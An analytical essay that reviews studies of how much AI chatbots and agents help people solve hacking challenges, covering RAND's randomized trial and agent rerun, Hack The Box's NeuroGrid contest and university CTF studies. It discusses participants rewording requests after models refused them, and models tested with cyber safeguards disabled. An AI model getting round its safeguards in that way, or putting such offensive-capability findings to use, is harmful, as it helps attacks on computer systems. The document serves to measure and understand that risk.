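AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people of modest skill attack computer systems. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let a randomly chosen half of them use AI chatbots. Those who finished with AI were faster than those who finished without it, but the difference could have been due to chance. In June 2026, four weeks after publishing those results, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour.

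### Eight hours, with or without a chatbot

Aguirre and colleagues built three attack chains of increasing difficulty. Together they covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each chain was a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished. Participants had eight hours, compared with one hour per machine in Meta's trial.

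RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The study was about attackers below expert level, so its technical group is not equivalent to Meta's experts, who included professional penetration testers. At a testing firm, the people most like RAND's participants are probably trainees and IT staff moving into security. The results for both groups are weak evidence about a tester with ten years of experience.

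The AI group used some of the best models available in 2025 as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control groups had no AI.

Comparing separate groups avoids the main flaw of Meta's trial, in which everyone used the AI second. But differences in ability between people add noise to that comparison, so a trial needs more people to detect the same effect.

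### How much faster the finishers were

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants did so 1.4 times as fast. Neither ratio was statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, so both ratios are presumably based almost entirely on the easiest one.

If about two thirds of people take between half and twice the typical time to finish, a rough calculation shows that eight finishers with AI and eight without would be just enough to make a ratio of 2.2 significant. With five finishers in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8, a slowdown, to 6.0. Since the novices' ratio was not significant, either very few of them finished in at least one of the groups, or their times varied more than this calculation assumes.

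A ratio of 1.4 is much harder to establish, because it would take about 34 finishers in each group under the same assumption. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence against a real gain for technical participants, and a gain of that size would be useful.

The two ratios are also weak evidence that novices gain more speed. Even with eight finishers in each of the four groups, a gap as wide as the one between 1.4 and 2.2 would often arise by chance. Aguirre and colleagues write only that the result "may suggest a larger uplift for novices". By contrast, SecurityBrief reports that elite teams gained the most from AI in Hack The Box's contest.

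### More novices finished the easiest chain

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

An uplift of 18 points would matter a good deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from *p* to *q*, each group needs about

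(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

people. If 10% of novices would finish without AI and 28% with it, that is 71 in each group, or about 140 novices. If the rates were 30% and 48%, it would be about 220. The whole trial had 157 people, and some of them were technical participants.

A trial would need far more people to show that novices gain more than technical participants. With completion rates around 30%, it would take roughly 1,500 participants to reliably detect a 13-point difference between the two groups' uplifts. RAND's results are consistent with AI narrowing gaps in skill, which Aguirre and colleagues say other studies have found, but are not strong evidence for it.

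The failures on the harder chains are more informative. Almost nobody finished those chains, with or without AI, so AI is unlikely to raise completion rates there by much, at least for people like these using 2025 chatbots. But the failures don't show whether AI made people faster. It could have helped someone get halfway through a hard chain in half the time, and that wouldn't appear in either the completion rate or the finishers' times.

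### Help with getting started

Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost to every task. They interpret this to mean that AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

This would explain why completion rates improved only on the easiest chain. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of getting through the opening from 50% to 80% but doesn't help after that. If 40% of those who get through the opening of an easy chain finish it, the completion rate rises from 20% to 32%. If only 2% do so on a hard chain, the rate rises from 1% to 1.6%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

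However, a gain measured in percentage points tends to shrink towards the end of a chain of questions, even if AI helps equally with each one. Few people get that far, so the difference between those with and without AI is small. The table shows an invented chain in which people must answer each question to reach the next. Without AI, they have a 50% chance of answering each question. AI raises that chance to 60%, either for the first question only or for all of them.

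| Share of starters who have answered | Without AI | AI helps with the first question only | AI helps with every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 25% | 30% | 36% |
| Question 3 | 12.5% | 15% | 21.6% |
| Question 4 | 6.3% | 7.5% | 13% |
| Question 5 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 7.8% |

In the last column, the gain falls from 10 points on the first question to less than 5 on the fifth, although the AI is equally useful throughout. The ratio of the two groups' success rates is a better guide, because it stays at 1.2 if AI helps only at the start but rises to 2.5 by the fifth question if AI helps throughout. So a large early gain in percentage points does not by itself show that the chatbots were useless later. The near-total failure on the harder chains is better evidence that they didn't help enough with the difficult steps.

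If the onboarding interpretation is right, the novices' speed ratio probably won't carry over to working testers, who already know how to start and are paid to keep going. Novices might not keep the advantage for long either. A chatbot can save a beginner most of the two hours it would take to work out how to use a scanner, but only once, because by the next job they would know how to use it anyway. An eight-hour trial of beginners can't distinguish a lasting gain in speed from time saved learning the tools.

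### Which way finisher bias could push the ratios

If the 18-point uplift is real, many of the novices who finished with AI would not have finished without it, so finisher bias affects the 2.2 figure.

This probably makes the AI look less helpful than it was. In the simplest case, AI speeds everyone up by the same factor, and the extra finishers are people who would have needed more than eight hours without it. Even with AI, they are slower than everyone who would have finished anyway. They raise the AI group's average time, so the measured speedup is too low.

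RAND's interpretation is consistent with this. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI. A novice who would have quit after two hours, but who succeeds after six because a chatbot encouraged them to continue, adds a slow time to the AI group's average.

The bias could also run the other way. Some novices may have lacked only one piece of basic knowledge and finished quickly once the chatbot supplied it. They would lower the AI group's average time even if no one who could already do the task became faster.

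Suppose, for example, that 30% of novices finish without AI, in 5 hours on average, and 48% finish with it. A speed ratio of 2.2 then means that those who finish with AI take about 2.3 hours on average. If everyone who would finish without AI would also finish with it, 30 of every 48 finishers with AI would have finished anyway. The speed ratio for those 30 depends on how long the other 18 took.

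| Average time of the 18 extra finishers | Average time with AI of the 30 who finish either way | Speed ratio for those 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 hours | 1.6 |
| 2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.1 |
| 3 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.7 |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 4.0 |

The same reported figure could therefore reflect either a modest gain or a very large one, even before allowing for chance. Finisher bias affects the technical participants' ratio less because AI added only 5 percentage points to their completion rate. If that rate rose from 60% to 65%, finishers took 3 hours without AI, and the extra finishers averaged between 1 and 5 hours, the true ratio would be between 1.3 and 1.6. Correcting for finisher bias would therefore probably widen the gap between novices and technical participants, though it could also close most of it.

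Counting everyone who fails as taking the full eight hours gives a much smaller speedup. In the novice example, the average time falls from 7.1 hours without AI to about 5.3 with it, a ratio of 1.35. On the harder chains, where nearly everyone ran out of time or gave up, the ratio would be close to 1. For a novice attempting an unfamiliar attack chain in 2025, this method gives a more realistic expectation than 2.2.

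### The time lost to refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or one in five participants with AI) needed three or more follow-ups, which Aguirre and colleagues say made them less efficient.

Penetration testers face the same problem, because a hired tester and a criminal type much the same requests. Meta's volunteers avoided it because they had an unmoderated model. RAND's ratios are therefore closer to what a tester with an ordinary subscription would have experienced in 2025, since they include the effect of moderation and Meta's timings don't.

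Rewording a request takes little time if it happens once. If each follow-up takes two minutes to write, wait for and read, three take six minutes. Removing six minutes from a novice's 2.3 hours in the example above would raise the speed ratio only from 2.2 to 2.3. Ten such episodes would take an hour, and without that hour the ratio would be 3.9.

Refusals can also hinder participants in ways that a count of follow-ups doesn't measure. Someone who gives up on the chatbot for one step has to do that step unaided, and if it is the hardest in the chain, they may not finish even with the AI's help on the others. This probably affects novices more, since a technical participant is more likely to know another way to do the step.

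Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not show how much refusals hindered them, because participants who relied on the AI more or got further into the attack had more chances to be refused. Measuring this properly would require randomly giving some participants a version of the same model without the safeguards.

### The same challenges with an AI agent

For the rerun, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. That is less than the cost of 20 minutes of a professional tester's time, which Lin and colleagues put at $60 an hour.

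The researchers deliberately gave the agent little help. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only to get around hung processes. The person running the agent was therefore free for most of the hour. If the same were true on real jobs, the tester's working time would fall by much more than the elapsed time.

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. This makes the exact times and costs slightly less reliable, but it can't explain the overall result, because the first model to attack a target had nobody else's work to build on.

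An agent that solves a harder challenge in under an hour cuts the elapsed time by a factor of more than eight for someone who would have spent the full eight hours and failed, and it also gives that person a solution. RAND's figures of 2.2 and 1.4 are therefore out of date as estimates of what current tools can do on challenges like these.

The rerun differed from the trial in at least three ways: it used newer models, ran them as agents and had no human participants. RAND's results can't show how much each change contributed. Better models presumably made fewer mistakes on the hard steps. Because the agents ran commands directly, no one had to copy text back and forth, notice which part of an error message mattered or decide what to ask next, all of which are hard for a novice. A tester choosing a tool today gets the newer model and the agent together, so the contribution of each matters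 less to them than to a researcher trying to explain the result.

The models alone had improved quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled in the eight months between August 2025, the date Sperisen and colleagues give for the trial's models, and April 2026, the date they give for the agent's capabilities. Trials that take months to run and publish will therefore describe older tools than the ones testers are using.

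### Why the rerun is not a trial of people

Like the contests between agents and professional testers, the rerun can't measure uplift, because it had no human participants working with the AI. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges within an hour, without any expertise. That is plausible, given how little the researchers contributed, but they did not time novices using the agent.

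Novices might do worse than the researchers did, because they may not notice that a process has hung or may interrupt an agent that is making good progress. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people would find installing and running the agent daunting, but add that chatbots can help with that too. On a CTF, these problems would probably delay novices by minutes rather than hours, so I expect a new trial with agents would show a much larger completion uplift than the first one did.

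The rerun is harder to interpret for experienced testers. RAND has no times for professionals on these challenges. Someone who could finish the easiest chain in 40 minutes would save little elapsed time with an agent that takes nearly as long, but might save much more on the harder chains. In a CTF, testers also don't have to do the work of checking the agent's answer.

Also, nobody was watching the target machines or trying to block the attack, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders. Success on RAND's chains did not guarantee success on longer ones, either. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps needed to compromise The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, was the first to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)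 reports that by December 2026 those two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

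## Hack The Box's contest between AI-assisted and human-only teams

In November 2025 Hack The Box, the training platform whose machines Meta had used in its trial, ran a hacking contest called NeuroGrid and compared teams that used AI agents with teams that did not. The contest had 1,078 active teams, which makes it far larger than any trial of AI assistance in hacking. Hack The Box reported that AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams overall and 4.1 times as fast among the top 5%. It sorted teams by how well they did in the contest, so these figures can't show whether the best hackers gain the most speed from AI. RAND's ratios hint at the opposite.

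### Two contests with the same challenges

NeuroGrid consisted of an AI-only contest and a human-only contest with the same 36 challenges, which covered nine domains at four levels of difficulty. Teams had 72 hours. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge.

A "team" could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the blogger diemoeve describes competing alone and finishing in the top four of the human-only contest.

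Some of the domains have little to do with penetration testing. One difficult coding challenge required an algorithm for a tree of up to 25,000 points. Web hacking and exploiting memory errors, two other domains, are much closer to a tester's work.

### What the agents and their operators did

The agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools, so they could start a target machine and submit a flag without a person's help. At least one of the top teams worked quite differently from the image of skilled hackers working alongside an AI, which Hack The Box suggests by calling the teams "AI-augmented" and stressing that humans were "in the loop".

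The developer of the hacking agent BoxPwnr, who uses the name 0ca, came fifth in the AI contest. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how 0ca supervised the agents by launching them, noticing when they stopped, and prompting them to try something else when they gave up. 0ca solved no challenges by hand. At first, six machines ran a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which solved eight challenges, including all four coding ones. Stronger models in BoxPwnr solved ten more. 0ca then used the programming tools Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, steering the model more closely in Cursor.

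CAI, an agent from the security company Alias Robotics, won the contest. The company's own account, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), attributes CAI's success to a "minimal-intervention architecture".

NeuroGrid is therefore more like the races between agents and professional testers than a trial of AI assistance. Its figures come at least partly from people who handed whole challenges to an agent, which Yu and colleagues call goal-level delegation. The agents also ran on 2025 models, which are now well behind the best.

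### Speed and solve rates by rank

Hack The Box compared the groups by solve rate, the share of teams that solved a given challenge, and by speed, the median solve time on each challenge among the teams that solved it. The team counts below are calculated from the given percentages of the 120 and 958 active teams.

| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams | Human-only teams | Solve-rate ratio | Speed ratio |
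|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 30 | about 240 | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 12 | about 96 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 6 | about 48 | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Three challenges, two of which involved exploiting memory errors, were not solved by any AI-assisted team.

AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage in solve rate across the whole field. That advantage shrank among the top teams, where their speed advantage was largest. It shrank partly because no team could solve more than 36 challenges, so an AI-assisted team could solve at most 1.2 times as many as a human-only team that solved 30.

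The solve rate measures output in a fixed time, and among the top 5% it was only 1.69 times as high with AI. Hack The Box's press release instead based its claim about output on the speed ratios, saying that elite teams produced "up to 4.1x more" in the set time. News reports repeated this claim, but it doesn't follow from the speed ratios.

The ratio of 1.4 for the whole field is also doubtful. Help Net Security reported that, among all teams that solved challenges, AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box's press release says only that "lower-performing" AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, often because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops.

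The conflict could come from averaging the speed ratios of separate challenges. Like averaging individual speedups, this can produce an apparent gain even when total time doesn't fall. Hack The Box averaged its solve-rate ratios this way, but its method note doesn't explain how it combined speeds across challenges.

### Why the solve rate is both "3.2 times" and "70% higher"

The larger figure covers every team that attempted a challenge. The smaller one covers only teams that solved at least one, whose average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without. Leaving out teams that solved nothing removes 517 human-only teams (more than half) but only 33 AI-assisted teams (just over a quarter). The remaining human-only teams are a more select group, so the AI advantage is smaller.

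Adding back the teams that solved nothing gives average solve rates of

27% × 87/120 = 19.6% with AI, and

16% × 441/958 = 7.4% without it.

The ratio is then about 2.7. The remaining gap to 3.2 probably arises because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the 36 ratios, so a challenge that hardly any human-only teams solved counts as much as an easy one. For example, if 40% of AI-assisted teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 6% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 6. These average 4, although the AI-assisted teams solved only 2.2 times as many challenges per team. The contest's easiest challenges show a smaller version of this effect. AI-assisted teams solved 42.6% of them and human-only teams 19.1%, a ratio of 2.2, but Hack The Box reports 2.4.

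For teams that made a serious attempt, 1.7 is probably the better guide. Many of the human-only teams that solved nothing may have looked around for an hour and left. Entrants to the AI contest first had to connect an agent, which presumably put off people who were only curious. However, 1.7 leaves out some of the benefit if weaker teams got their first flag only because of AI.

Some of Hack The Box's figures for elite teams are inconsistent. It describes the top teams as near parity in coding and reverse engineering, with solve-rate ratios of 2.09 and 2.17, but it reports a lower ratio of 1.69 for the top 5% across all domains. If coding and reverse engineering had some of the smallest gaps, the overall average could hardly be as low as 1.69, so Hack The Box may have mislabelled one of the figures.

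### When the clock started

The method note for NeuroGrid does not define when a solve time begins. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, Hack The Box's August 2026 research brief on its other contests, counts minutes "from event start", and the company may well have done the same for NeuroGrid. If so, a team's time for a challenge includes any time before it started the challenge, even if the team was asleep, solving other challenges or yet to arrive.

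Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a rival AI team that started 15 hours late. In an earlier Hack The Box contest, Anthropic also entered its model late and calculated that the model, Claude, would have come 22nd out of 161 teams if it had started on time.

Running several agents at once could distort the comparison even more. A person and an agent might each need exactly one hour per challenge, with 12 challenges to solve. The person, solving them one at a time, would finish them after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 hours, with a median of 6.5 hours. Six copies of the agent would solve six challenges in the first hour and the other six in the second, with a median of 1.5 hours. The speed ratio would be 4.3, although the agent was no faster than the person at any challenge.

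That is close to the 4.1 that Hack The Box reports for elite teams, and the top AI-assisted teams worked through many challenges quickly. CAI solved 15 in the first hour. Parallel work may not explain the whole gap, however, because the agents were probably faster on many individual challenges too, and human-only teams with several members could also divide up the work.

Parallel work shortens the elapsed time, but it is less clear how much working time it saves. 0ca had to keep restarting agents over several days, and regretted being limited by "money and time/health".

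If timing instead started when a team opened a challenge, the time spent on earlier challenges would affect the measurement less. But a team that opened every challenge on the first evening to decide where to begin would look slow.

Under either definition, the times cover only teams that solved a challenge, so finisher bias affects them. The three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved have no AI time, which removes some of AI's worst results from the speed comparison. On other hard challenges, the bias could make AI look slower than it was, because AI lets weaker teams finish too. This probably happened in RAND's trial.

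### Ranking teams by their results

Hack The Box treats a team's final rank as a measure of its members' skill. It labels the whole field "early career", the top 25% "mid career" and the top 5% "elite", and concludes that the speed advantage "scales sharply with expertise". But rank is a result of the contest, so it also depends on how long a team played and how good its agent was. A tester with 20 years of experience who stopped after an hour would rank near the bottom, and a newcomer with an excellent agent could rank near the top.

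Ranking teams by their results can create the reported pattern even if skill makes no difference. Suppose everyone is equally skilled and every human-only team takes four hours per challenge. Of 100 AI-assisted teams, ten happen to have an agent that takes one hour, while the other 90 also take four hours. Those ten will be the top 10% of AI-assisted teams, so the speed ratio between AI-assisted and human-only teams will be 4 in the top 10% and 1 at the median.

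Something like this probably happened at NeuroGrid. 0ca placed fifth out of 120, in the top 5% and among the six AI-assisted teams that Hack The Box calls elite. The result depended mainly on which models 0ca chose and how much 0ca spent on them, though 0ca may also be a very good hacker. 0ca was cautious about the budget, so 0ca didn't try Codex with GPT-5.1 until the last day, when Codex solved two hard and two medium challenges. Starting with it could have improved 0ca's rank without any change in hacking ability.

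Speed can also affect rank directly. In the earlier Hack The Box contest between AI and human teams, several AI teams had nearly the same score, and CAI placed first among them because it reached its final flag 30 minutes before the next team. If NeuroGrid broke ties the same way, choosing the top teams partly meant choosing the fast ones. This would affect both contests, but more so the one where teams' speeds varied more.

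Six teams are also too few for a reliable estimate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI passed 10,500 points in 64 minutes, while 0ca took more than 24 hours. Both were in the elite group, yet CAI was more than 22 times faster. With such a wide spread, replacing one team could change the ratio considerably, and Hack The Box gives no margin of error.

A fairer comparison would sort people by how well they performed before the contest, perhaps on Hack The Box's training platform. The company could then have tested whether strong hackers gained more from AI than weak ones, although teams would still have chosen whether to use it.

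### Who entered, and who published the results

That choice matters because the AI contest attracted people who build hacking agents. It offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams, and both Alias Robotics and 0ca had developed their own systems before entering. A typical tester who had just subscribed to an agent would probably do worse than they did. But some human-only teams might have used AI secretly, and nobody knows the net result of these effects.

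Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, including the finding that AI works best in expert hands. It sells security training, and its advice for every career stage includes spending on training or on keeping skilled staff. In October 2026, it launched a product that tests companies' AI agents and scores how well staff work with AI (Lagonsin, 2026, *Hack The Box launches AI range for enterprise security teams*).

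This is a better reason to doubt the interpretation than to doubt the raw results. Participants' accounts support some of the results. CAI's 41 flags out of 45 is consistent with the reported 32 challenges out of 36, since some challenges had several flags, and 0ca independently lists three challenges that no AI team solved. Hack The Box also published some findings that make AI look worse, including the slowdown among weaker teams.

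### Faster solves from 2024 to 2026

In its August 2026 brief, Hack The Box compared three years of its annual contest for company teams. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026, a drop of just over 12 hours, or 47%, in two years. Two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026.

These figures don't measure how much faster anyone became at solving a particular challenge. The challenges, entrants and tools all changed, and Hack The Box acknowledges that it cannot isolate a single cause. It still calls AI "a leading accelerator", mainly because of its NeuroGrid results. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* that Hack The Box's researchers accept that the findings don't establish that AI improved teams' performance.

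The day each contest began may explain part of the fall. The 2024 contest began on a Saturday, according to the contest directory CTFtime, while the 2025 and 2026 contests began on a Friday. The entrants were company teams, and some presumably play during working hours. Such a team could begin at once in a contest that started on Friday, but might not record its first solve until Monday, nearly two days in, if the contest started on Saturday. However, the 2026 contest lasted 120 hours, compared with 96 in 2024, which left more time for late solves and should have raised the median.

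About 80% of the fall came between the 2024 and 2025 contests, before the most capable AI agents appeared, so its timing doesn't closely match the agents' progress. Chatbots could have contributed during that year, but so could an easier set of challenges.

In 2026 Hack The Box let people use AI as a "co-pilot" but banned autonomous solving. Teams registered 93 agent accounts, which submitted 4.2% of the flags. Even if all of those flags came early, excluding them would move the median only to about the 52nd percentile of all solves. Any large effect of AI on the median must therefore have come from people who used it through their own accounts, and Hack The Box has no count of them.

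The median could also hide a real gain in speed. A team that solves one challenge an hour for ten hours has a median solve time of 5.5 hours. If AI doubles its speed and it still works for ten hours, it solves 20 challenges, but the median barely changes, at 5.25 hours. The median falls by half only if the team runs out of challenges it can solve.

Agent accounts were much more common among the strongest teams, appearing in 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the next 75. Agents may have helped those teams reach the top, or teams that were already strong may have been quicker to adopt them.

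## How beginners and students used AI in two hacking-contest studies

Hack The Box ranked teams only by their results, so its contest could not separate skill at hacking from skill at using AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, measured the two separately at a university contest and also read what people typed to their AI assistant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student new to hacking. Neither study can show how much faster AI makes people, but both help explain why some people get much more out of it than others.

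### A 24-hour contest with an AI assistant

The contest took place at William & Mary, an American university. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. Teams had 24 hours to solve 17 challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. The challenges were new, so the AI models could not have seen published solutions.

Tang and colleagues gave participants an assistant called CTFriend, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. It could search a library of hacking references, but participants ran the suggested commands and submitted the flags themselves, so it worked much like a chatbot. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 people. Participants could also use other AI products, according to William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer*, so these messages probably don't cover all their AI use.

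The study had no comparison group without AI, because everyone in it had CTFriend and the researchers don't report whether the other 54 contestants used AI. It can therefore explain differences between AI users, but not how much AI increased their speed or completion rate.

### Hacking expertise and AI expertise

Before the contest, participants rated their own skill in each area of hacking, and Tang and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for hacking expertise. They measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges each person had already solved with AI. Up to five counted as low and more than five as high.

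| Hacking expertise | AI expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Generally the highest scores |
| Low | High | 64% had intermediate to high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge |
| High | Low | Two of three people solved at most one challenge |
| Low | Low | 85% solved at most one challenge |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AI expertise can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. They also suggest that people who know hacking but are new to AI may do badly, but the evidence for this comes from two people.

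The group sizes are also inconsistent. The study's demographic table lists 22 people with low hacking expertise and 22 with low AI expertise. If only three people had high hacking expertise and low AI expertise, then 19 were low in both, which leaves three with low hacking expertise and high AI expertise. But 64% of three people is not a whole number. The percentages would fit a group of 11, so the researchers may have defined the groups differently in different parts of the paper.

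A bigger problem is that the measure of AI expertise also measures hacking experience. Anyone who has solved ten security challenges with AI has probably learned something about hacking from them, and may also be more motivated. A better measure would test how well people use AI on tasks unrelated to security.

A much larger study found no sign that general experience with AI helps. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, followed 309 students through a 15-week security course with CTF-style challenges and an AI tutor based on GPT-4o. Neither students' prior security knowledge nor how often they used AI outside the course predicted whether they completed a challenge. However, students completed about nine in ten of the challenges they discussed with the tutor, so there was little variation to predict. The tutor was also instructed to guide students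 with questions rather than give them answers, so skill at getting a solution out of an AI would have helped less than in the contest.

### A useful way to prompt and a wasteful one

Participants with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave CTFriend, compared with 27% for those with low AI expertise. These rates exclude about a third of the tasks that had ended, because their outcome was unclear from the conversation. One researcher classified all the conversations, so the rates are less reliable than a count of captured flags.

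The most useful approach was to give the model information it couldn't get on its own. Participants described what they had observed, suggested an explanation, and included the result of each step in the next request. One high-scoring team, for example, told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Recognising that such a delay matters takes some knowledge of hacking, so some of what looks like skill at prompting may be skill at hacking.

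In the wasteful pattern, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping", participants pasted in the whole challenge, asked for a solution, and asked again when the answer failed. Among the lowest-scoring teams and those who knew least about hacking, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge led to another such request for the same challenge. The paper's main text gives a 13% success rate for this approach, but its appendix defines the same figure as a failure rate, so it is unclear how often the approach worked.

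Retrying can help, but these participants would have had a better chance if they had started a new conversation each time. They repeated the request in the same conversation, where the model still had its failed answers in context and was likely to build on them. If each fresh attempt had a 20% chance of success, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

Asking the model to solve a whole challenge can also make sense. High-scoring teams often did this early in the contest, presumably to collect easy points, and later broke harder challenges into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams gave the model larger tasks as time went on.

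Even experienced participants usually ran whatever the assistant suggested. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands, and the median time between a suggestion and the participant's message with the resulting output was 23 seconds. An average conversation had about 14 messages, half of them from the participant, so seven rounds of copying at 23 seconds each would take less than three minutes. Participants probably lost much more time when neither they nor the model identified an approach as hopeless.

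Some beginners did well by asking the assistant for explanations. One participant with no hacking experience repeatedly asked about unfamiliar ideas, used the answers to give the assistant new tasks, and finished second among participants with no experience. This person later said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

Tompkins and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference among their students. In longer conversations, students who asked specific questions completed 90.7% of challenges, while those who mostly pasted in code and errors completed 87.5%. The gap grew from less than one percentage point in the first part of the course to 14.3 points in the last. The AI tutor had access to each student's terminal and latest file, so it had some of the context it needed even when students described their problem badly. This may be one reason the overall gap was so much smaller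 than in the contest. Students chose how to ask, and those who understood a challenge better would have found it easier to ask a specific question, so the gap may partly reflect how well they understood the challenges.

### Agents using the same models

Tang and colleagues also ran four AI agents on the contest's challenges, testing each agent with the three models that participants could use. The best was a private system that had done well in the AI half of Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest. Using Sonnet 4.5, it solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code, also with Sonnet 4.5, solved 11. The average human team solved about four.

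The researchers see this as evidence that people's prompts were the bottleneck. The models could clearly do more than most participants got out of them. But the agents had other advantages besides better prompts:

- They could run commands and read the results themselves.
- They had up to three attempts at each challenge.
- The researchers tried six sets of instructions for Claude Code and reported the results of the best.

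Removing the human did not guarantee a high score, either. With the same Sonnet 4.5 model, an agent built by New York University researchers solved seven challenges, and the agent from the Cybench test solved only three. Both had more restrictive tools. The software around the model therefore mattered a great deal, and CTFriend may have held participants back as much as their prompts did. Researchers could isolate the effect of prompting by giving an agent the participants' instructions, then an expert's, and comparing the results.

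Tang and colleagues write that the best agent needed roughly four hours, about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative runtime. Those four hours seem to leave out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it failed. The average times they report for each type of challenge add up to 14.7 hours over all 17 challenges, and the reported $95 in model fees covers all 17. The human figure, like the 40 hours in XBOW's test, is apparently the time allowed rather than the time worked, so the one-fifth figure doesn't measure how much faster the agent was.

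With occasional hints from its developers, the best agent later solved two of the five challenges it had failed. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person told it to read the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The agent might have solved one of these challenges alone with more time, but this example suggests that a short intervention by someone who knows the field can save a lot of effort.

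Newer agents may solve easy challenges with hardly any prompting skill from the user. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) built an agent that solved twenty challenges from a beginners' university contest in under ten minutes. But one of their interviewees described a youth event where the organisers provided a deliberately limited model. Many teams failed to get it to solve the challenges, then gave up instead of trying the challenges themselves.

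### One novice's hours on five challenges

Schachner and Wachter studied one computer science student, Schachner herself, who had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never entered a CTF or done a penetration test. She used CAI, the agent framework that later won NeuroGrid's AI contest, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginner challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, a national contest.

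For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had attempted the contest's challenges. The respondents classed themselves into groups, and the table shows each group's averages beside the student's hours.

| Challenge | Student with CAI | Beginners | Intermediates | Advanced | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1.0 | – | 0.95 | – | 0.1 |
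| Nokia | 1.0 | 5.12 | 1.67 | – | 1.0 |
| KDF_Dream | 10.0 (unsolved) | – | 4.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4.0 | – | 7.67 | – | – |

The student was faster than the average intermediate on two challenges, about as fast on one and much slower on two. On CorpoFeed, CAI could not use a debugger correctly, so she had to work out part of the attack by hand. On KDF_Dream, a cryptography challenge, she tried 20 approaches in ten hours without success.

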